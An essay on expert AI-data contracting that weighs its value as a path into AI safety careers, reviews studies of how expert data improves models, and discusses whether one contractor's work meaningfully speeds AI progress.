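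80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports answers from 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI. They strongly advised people to publish their work and get to know others in the field. For training, they most often recommended BlueDot's courses, followed by fellowships such as Talos and MATS. Several said a course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background for jobs outside technical research. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want a strong track record, independence and serious concern about AI risk. BlueDot was promoting its own free 30-hour course, and MATS also has an interest in showing that fellowships work, but the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours gave similar advice.

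*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses safety and security roles on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Research was a main skill for 43% of these roles, policy for 24%, software engineering for 21%, data for 2.3% and law for 1.2%. Many jobs, especially senior ones, never appear on the board. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, beginners also face a lot of competition because fellowships and similar programmes already supply plenty of young researchers.

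None of this shows what happens to contractors who apply for safety jobs. There appear to be no published figures on how many vendor contractors later get one, and no well-known example of someone who did. Tens of thousands of people do this work, so some probably have made the move.

There is better evidence that other routes lead to careers in AI safety. In an old recruitment post, METR wrote that many of its research assistants from earlier that year had become full-time researchers. They had designed tasks and reviewed how models performed, which is similar to what contractors do, but they worked full-time with METR's own researchers. One MATS staff member spent seven years as a data analyst for a baseball team and changed careers in 2025 after taking part in BlueDot courses and AI Safety Camp.

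### Paid work for safety organisations

Safety organisations sometimes pay outsiders to write or test tasks, and this work can be much easier to show to an employer. METR paid one contributor for a task in HCAST, a set of tasks it uses to measure the length of the jobs AI can complete. The contributor then published *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, which criticises METR's method. For example, METR paid the contributor and a tester more if the tester reported spending longer on the task, which gave both a reason to exaggerate.

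The contributor also reanalysed METR's results using only tasks that had never been public, which moved the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks to 2039. METR's researchers replied that the analysis had left out the easiest tasks. Including them moved the date back to 2030, and the contributor corrected the post and thanked the researchers. The whole discussion is public, so any employer can see how the contributor responded to the mistake.

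METR has also paid people to attempt tasks so that it could compare their performance with AI's. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses. Applicants didn't need formal credentials because METR judged them on a sample task. The work was good practice for applying to join METR's staff, whom it chooses using coding tests, take-home tasks and short work trials, according to METR's *Careers*.

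The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a competition for new tests of AI systems in late 2024. UK AISI's *Evals bounty* gives an expected reward of £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, or £100 to £200 per hour of development. Applicants submitted a design and received feedback before the next stage. The competition has closed. According to Contracts Finder (2025), a £2.3 million contract to run the institute's fund for outside evaluations ended in March 2025, so these opportunities can be as short-lived as a vendor project.

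A nonprofit can also leave contributors unaware of who is funding their work. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, paid mathematicians to write problems for the FrontierMath test. OpenAI had commissioned the test and owned the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many contributors didn't know an AI company was sponsoring the work, although Epoch was free to tell them. Epoch AI owns its newer collection of unsolved problems, but OpenAI has bought access to the programs that check the solutions. It's worth asking any organisation who is paying for the work and who will be able to use it.

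Fellowships usually involve more supervision than contracting, but may pay less. For example, 10a Labs offered students $25 to $32.50 an hour for a red-teaming fellowship, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. An expert could earn several times as much from a vendor, so savings from a few months of contracting could help support them through a fellowship.

### Three contractors

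A virologist who writes biosecurity evaluations has the best chance of turning contracting into a safety job. The work might involve writing questions that test whether a model can help someone fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. Few people can write such questions well, and the virologist learns on the contract how to turn laboratory knowledge into a fair test. The questions would be hard to publish even without a confidentiality agreement, because they might help an attacker, so a reference matters even more than usual. The contract could well be worth more than a fellowship if the virologist works directly with a lab's safety researchers, but for one who only uploads questions to a vendor's platform, the main qualification for a safety job is still the years spent in virology.

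Grading contract memos has little to do with a career in AI safety. Only 44 of the 3,654 advertised roles listed law as a main skill, and 27 of those also required policy skills. Grading memos doesn't teach a lawyer how governments regulate AI. The lawyer would do better to spend some of those hours responding to a public consultation on AI rules or publishing an analysis of a new law. 80,000 Hours found that one to three years of policy experience, which can include legal work, is enough to start having an impact in an AI policy role. Income from grading could support the lawyer while they gain that experience.

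A computer science graduate who compares coding answers gets some useful practice at judging code. MATS found that experienced engineers are much better than juniors at noticing when AI-written code is badly designed, and organisations expect this skill to become more valuable. But the graduate has no senior engineer to explain which judgements were wrong, and may learn only to choose the better of two mediocre answers. Building a small evaluation and publishing the code would teach more and give employers something to inspect. If the graduate needs the money, a few hours of comparisons each week are fine, as long as they leave time to finish the project.

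## Whether the work makes AI more capable, and how much one person adds

Some people who worry about AI risk refuse expert contracting however good the pay, because they think it helps labs build more dangerous systems. Their argument has four premises:

1. Expert data makes AI models more capable.
2. Faster growth in capabilities raises the risk of a catastrophe.
3. One more contractor makes that growth faster.
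4. Nothing else about the work outweighs the harm.

There is good evidence that expert data improves models, but very little about how much difference one contractor makes.

### Measured gains from expert data

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HealthBench prompts and tested each version on the prompts they had held back.

| Training method | Score |
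|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge model rates each answer, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge model compares each answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues, who work for the vendor Scale AI, found that physicians' rubrics beat the judge's unaided ratings by 11 points. But a model's rubrics were just as useful when it had a good answer to work from, and scored about four points lower when it didn't. So an expert may need to supply only the answer and let a model turn it into a rubric. The model trained in the study was tiny compared with those that frontier labs train.

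Surge AI has tested its own data on a much larger model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained five versions of the model, each on a different set of tasks from Surge's experts, and compared them with the original on twelve tests. Every score rose, by 4.5 to 13.8 points, though one of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The table shows one test for each set of tasks.

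| Training tasks | Test | Who built the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to real software | SWE-bench Pro V2 | Another group | 86.9% | 92.1% |
| Requests with many conditions | MultiChallenge | Another group | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Office work in a simulated company | AutomationBench | Another group | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Reading professional charts | Chartography | Surge AI | 39.4% | 50.6% |
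| Questions about business documents | GDP.pdf | Surge AI | 10.4% | 24.2% |

In one AutomationBench task, the model had to send statements to clients who owed money, following company policy. A manager's message in the inbox set a minimum balance for sending one. The original model never opened the inbox and sent a statement to a client who owed less than the minimum. The version trained on office work read the message first and sent only the correct statement. Across the whole test, the share of tasks in which the model never opened the inbox or the chat application fell from 74% to 41%.

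Mehta and Chen compared the trained models only with the original model. Their results show that training on expert tasks works, but cheaper tasks might have worked too. The gains also didn't extend to every similar test. The model trained on software tasks did no better than the original on SWE-bench Verified, another coding test.

### Whether labs still need experts

Labs would need fewer experts if models could write good training tasks themselves, and there are signs that they can. *WorkFactory* (2026) describes a system that built 112,686 professional tasks in 612 occupations. All three models trained on the tasks improved on four tests of professional work. In *FinEvo* (2026), a model practised on 88 machine-generated finance tasks, and its success rate on 22 others rose from 22.7% to 29.1%.

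Other results are weaker. Training on 172 machine-made tasks added only 0.4 points in *FinanceHarness* (2026), and *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that the rubrics that models write unaided only moderately match the ones people write. Machine-made tasks may also help frontier labs less than they help other developers. The *WorkFactory* models learned from a "teacher" model, and a lab that already has the best model can't find a better teacher.

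Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, expects experts to stay in demand. In an October 2025 interview with economist Tyler Cowen (*Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Conversations with Tyler), he said that models were quickly becoming able to automate 50% or 75% of what experts do, but would struggle with the last 25% for a very long time. The percentages were rough guesses, and Mercor's business depends on the last 25% staying difficult. Foody also said that most high-end knowledge workers could be training models within five years. More recently, he has argued that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve.

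Experts can still find tasks that models fail. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), another Surge AI paper, tested models on healthcare tasks that would take a professional about 14 hours on average and finance tasks that would take about 17. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed only about 24% of its attempts. The test is strict, because a typical task has around 50 criteria and missing any one of them fails the attempt.

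OpenAI also still relies on thousands of human contractors, several of whom lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. If AI-written judgements were good enough, OpenAI could presumably produce them itself and save the money. For now, expert data does seem to make models more capable, although experts may end up doing a smaller part of each task.

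### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

People who want slower progress argue that safety research and regulation need time, and that competition pushes labs to release systems before anyone knows how to control them. Others think a delay could make things worse, because the world would keep building computer chips and the next advance could be larger and more sudden. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, replies that chipmakers expand production partly because the labs buy their chips. Some people also hope that a careful lab can stay ahead of reckless ones, but this is a reason to help only if such a lab exists and the contractor knows who the client is.

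People who want slower AI progress have more reason to worry about expert data now than they did in 2024. At that time, 80,000 Hours thought that larger models and more computing power did most to bring very powerful AI closer, and that post-training did less. Since then, reinforcement learning on tasks has become a standard stage of training. Better products also attract investment, which pays for larger models.

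The subject of the data matters as well. A training environment for machine learning engineering could help AI speed up its own development. It's much harder to see how a rubric for a conversation about insulin would do that, except by making the lab's product more popular.

### How much one contractor adds

In 2025, a recent computer science graduate posted *Is it ethical to work in AI “content evaluation”?* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. The graduate freelanced on a platform run by Google, comparing chatbots' answers, checking code and reviewing how models handled harmful requests. The models weren't cutting-edge, but the graduate worried about contributing to an AI arms race and couldn't work out whether or how the tasks would affect powerful future systems.

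In reply, someone who works on safety at Google DeepMind disclosed a conflict of interest and suggested thinking through exactly how the work could lead to a bad outcome, weighing that against the benefits, and comparing the graduate's work with that of an average replacement.

The graduate also asked on a second forum, where people mostly discussed who would take the job if the graduate didn't. One thought it was better for the job to go to someone who worried about AI risk, though a contractor who follows the client's instructions has little chance to act on that worry. Another had worked in restaurants despite concerns about animal welfare, and thought contracting was similar because the company would easily find someone else. A third agreed that the graduate was easy to replace, but thought even safety tasks did more to speed up the AI race than to make AI safe, which would make the graduate's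 effect tiny but still harmful.

A simple market model gives a way to estimate the effect. Suppose a contractor offers one more hour of work. Pay falls very slightly, so labs buy a little more work and other contractors offer a little less. The total number of hours rises by:

**e_d ÷ (e_d + e_s)**

Here e_d is the size of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the hours labs buy change when pay changes by 1%. The size of the elasticity of supply, e_s, is the same percentage for the hours contractors offer.

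If the elasticity of demand (e_d) were 0.5 and the elasticity of supply (e_s) were 2, an extra hour offered would add 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 hours to the total worked. In a market of 1,000 hours, if new contractors offered 10 more, pay would fall by 0.4%, so labs would buy two more hours and existing contractors would work eight fewer. There appear to be no published estimates of these elasticities for expert data, so the real figure could be quite different.

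The model also assumes that pay adjusts freely. If a vendor has fixed its rate and has a queue of equally good applicants, one person's refusal changes almost nothing, because the vendor takes the next applicant. If the vendor can't fill the project at that rate, every hour someone works adds an hour to the project's total.

Rare specialists are harder to replace because few other people can do the work, whatever it pays. If e_s for virologists who can design fair tests were 0.2, and e_d were still 0.5, an extra hour from one of them would add about 0.7 hours to the total worked. A vendor that can't find a second virologist may have to delay the project or drop it.

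The formula counts only hours, so it misses differences in quality. Suppose one lawyer writes 90 usable rubrics in the time a replacement would take to write 75. The lawyer adds 15 rubrics even if the vendor could have filled the job the same day. Passing a selection process is some evidence of being better than the next applicant, and if the work is harmful, being better at it increases the harm. The graduate guessed that most replacements would be better at coding tasks, which would mean that staying in the job slowed progress very slightly. For someone who thinks the work is harmful and judges it only by its effects, that is a reason to stay.

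Most contractors contribute very little of the total effect. If Mercor's 30,000 weekly contractors worked ten hours each, one person's ten hours would be 1/30,000 of the total at that one vendor, or 1/150,000 after allowing for replacement at the illustrative rate above. But Foody told Cowen that Mercor can pay poets $150 an hour because a model can use what they teach it with billions of users. A tiny share of an effect that large can still matter, especially to someone who thinks the possible harm includes human extinction.

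### Taking part in work that someone else would do

Some people think it is wrong to take part in harmful work even if refusing would change nothing. A driver who knowingly delivers stolen goods can't excuse it by pointing out that the thieves had another driver ready. In its advice on jobs at AI companies, 80,000 Hours similarly says that common sense gives a strong reason to avoid harmful work even if it would get done anyway.

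The excuse that someone else would do the work is also less convincing when thousands of people rely on it. Each physician may be easy to replace, but labs couldn't get physicians' rubrics if every physician refused. Someone might therefore refuse as part of a wider boycott, or so that they can ask others to refuse.

It is hard to say how much involvement is too much. A subscriber to ChatGPT also helps pay for the next model, and most people wouldn't call that complicity. Contractors are more closely involved because they make part of the product, but they are further from the decisions than the engineers who train the model. On this view, a contractor who thinks labs are acting recklessly has a good reason to refuse the work, however small its effect, but someone who is unsure whether faster progress is harmful at all has much less reason to.

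### Whether safety data is different

Data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, or that exposes its faults, seems easier to defend. But it can also make a model more useful and easier to sell. While considering their data company, Putz and Laine worried that better data might only make models look aligned on the surface, which could make labs overconfident and lead investors to put more money into AI. They still thought the benefits were probably greater, because methods that improve the behaviour of current models seemed likely to help with later ones.

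80,000 Hours is less confident about that. It expects the work that makes current systems safe and useful to be fairly different from what much more powerful systems will need. It also warns in its career review that people who collect data for alignment must be able to judge when to refuse a project. Most contractors know too little about their projects to judge this.

The Surge AI experiments show how much the content of the data can matter. In the office tasks, the experts' rubrics listed what the model must not do as well as what it must do, and the model got no reward if it broke a prohibition. The model trained on these tasks nearly doubled its success rate on AutomationBench, while the share of tasks in which it broke a rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. The model trained on business documents also completed more AutomationBench tasks, but it broke rules in 40.0% of them, up from 34.7%.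 Mehta and Chen measured compliance with ordinary office rules, which are far removed from catastrophic risk. Even so, an expert who writes good prohibitions may make a model both more capable and more careful.

Choosing only safety tasks is therefore a reasonable policy for contractors who can find out how the lab will use their work, but the graduate on LessWrong expected to earn less by being selective. A contractor also adds little safety if another qualified person would have found the same dangerous fault. A safety task is most worth doing when few people could do it as well and the client has agreed to act on the results.

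### What the dispute over lab jobs means for contractors

A similar dispute concerns safety staff at frontier labs. Remmelt thinks technical safety researchers do more harm than good by working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, because their methods help the companies sell more general systems and their managers can move them to commercial projects. Remmelt also thinks their presence helps the companies recruit idealistic people and lobby politicians, and doubts that safety research can keep up with the growth of the models.

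Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours disagreed in the same discussion, writing that for some people the best career step can be a job at a lab, even one outside safety. Derek Shiller argued that safety staff can see what a lab is doing, influence colleagues over lunch and report reckless behaviour. Remmelt agreed that whistleblowing could change the balance, but saw little sign that staff would do it.

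Contractors get very few of these advantages, because they rarely meet the lab's researchers and have no say in its plans. Remmelt's point about helping companies sell their systems still applies to contractors, though each one helps much less than a full-time engineer. The case for joining a lab therefore mostly doesn't apply to contracting, unless the contractor works directly with the lab's safety team.

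80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at AI labs, but it made one concession after Remmelt complained. It removed a software engineering job on a "Human Data Team" from its job board because the role looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had suggested.

### Other benefits and donations

Expert data can do good directly. A physician's rubric may stop a chatbot from giving someone dangerous advice about insulin, and that person benefits whatever happens to AI in the long run. Income from contracting can also pay for retraining or a donation.

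The graduate considered giving part of the earnings to AI safety organisations. A fair estimate of what this achieves counts only the money that contracting adds. Suppose a chemist can earn $90 an hour from contracting or $60 from tutoring. A hundred hours of contracting pays $9,000, but tutoring would have paid $6,000, so contracting adds only $3,000 before tax to what the chemist could donate.

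If the chemist is easy to replace, donating $3,000 to a well-run safety organisation could plausibly do more good than the contracting does harm. The case is much weaker for a rare specialist who builds training environments for AI research. Nobody can estimate the good or the harm with much confidence, and a donation planned for later may never happen. Donating also won't satisfy someone who thinks taking part is wrong in itself.
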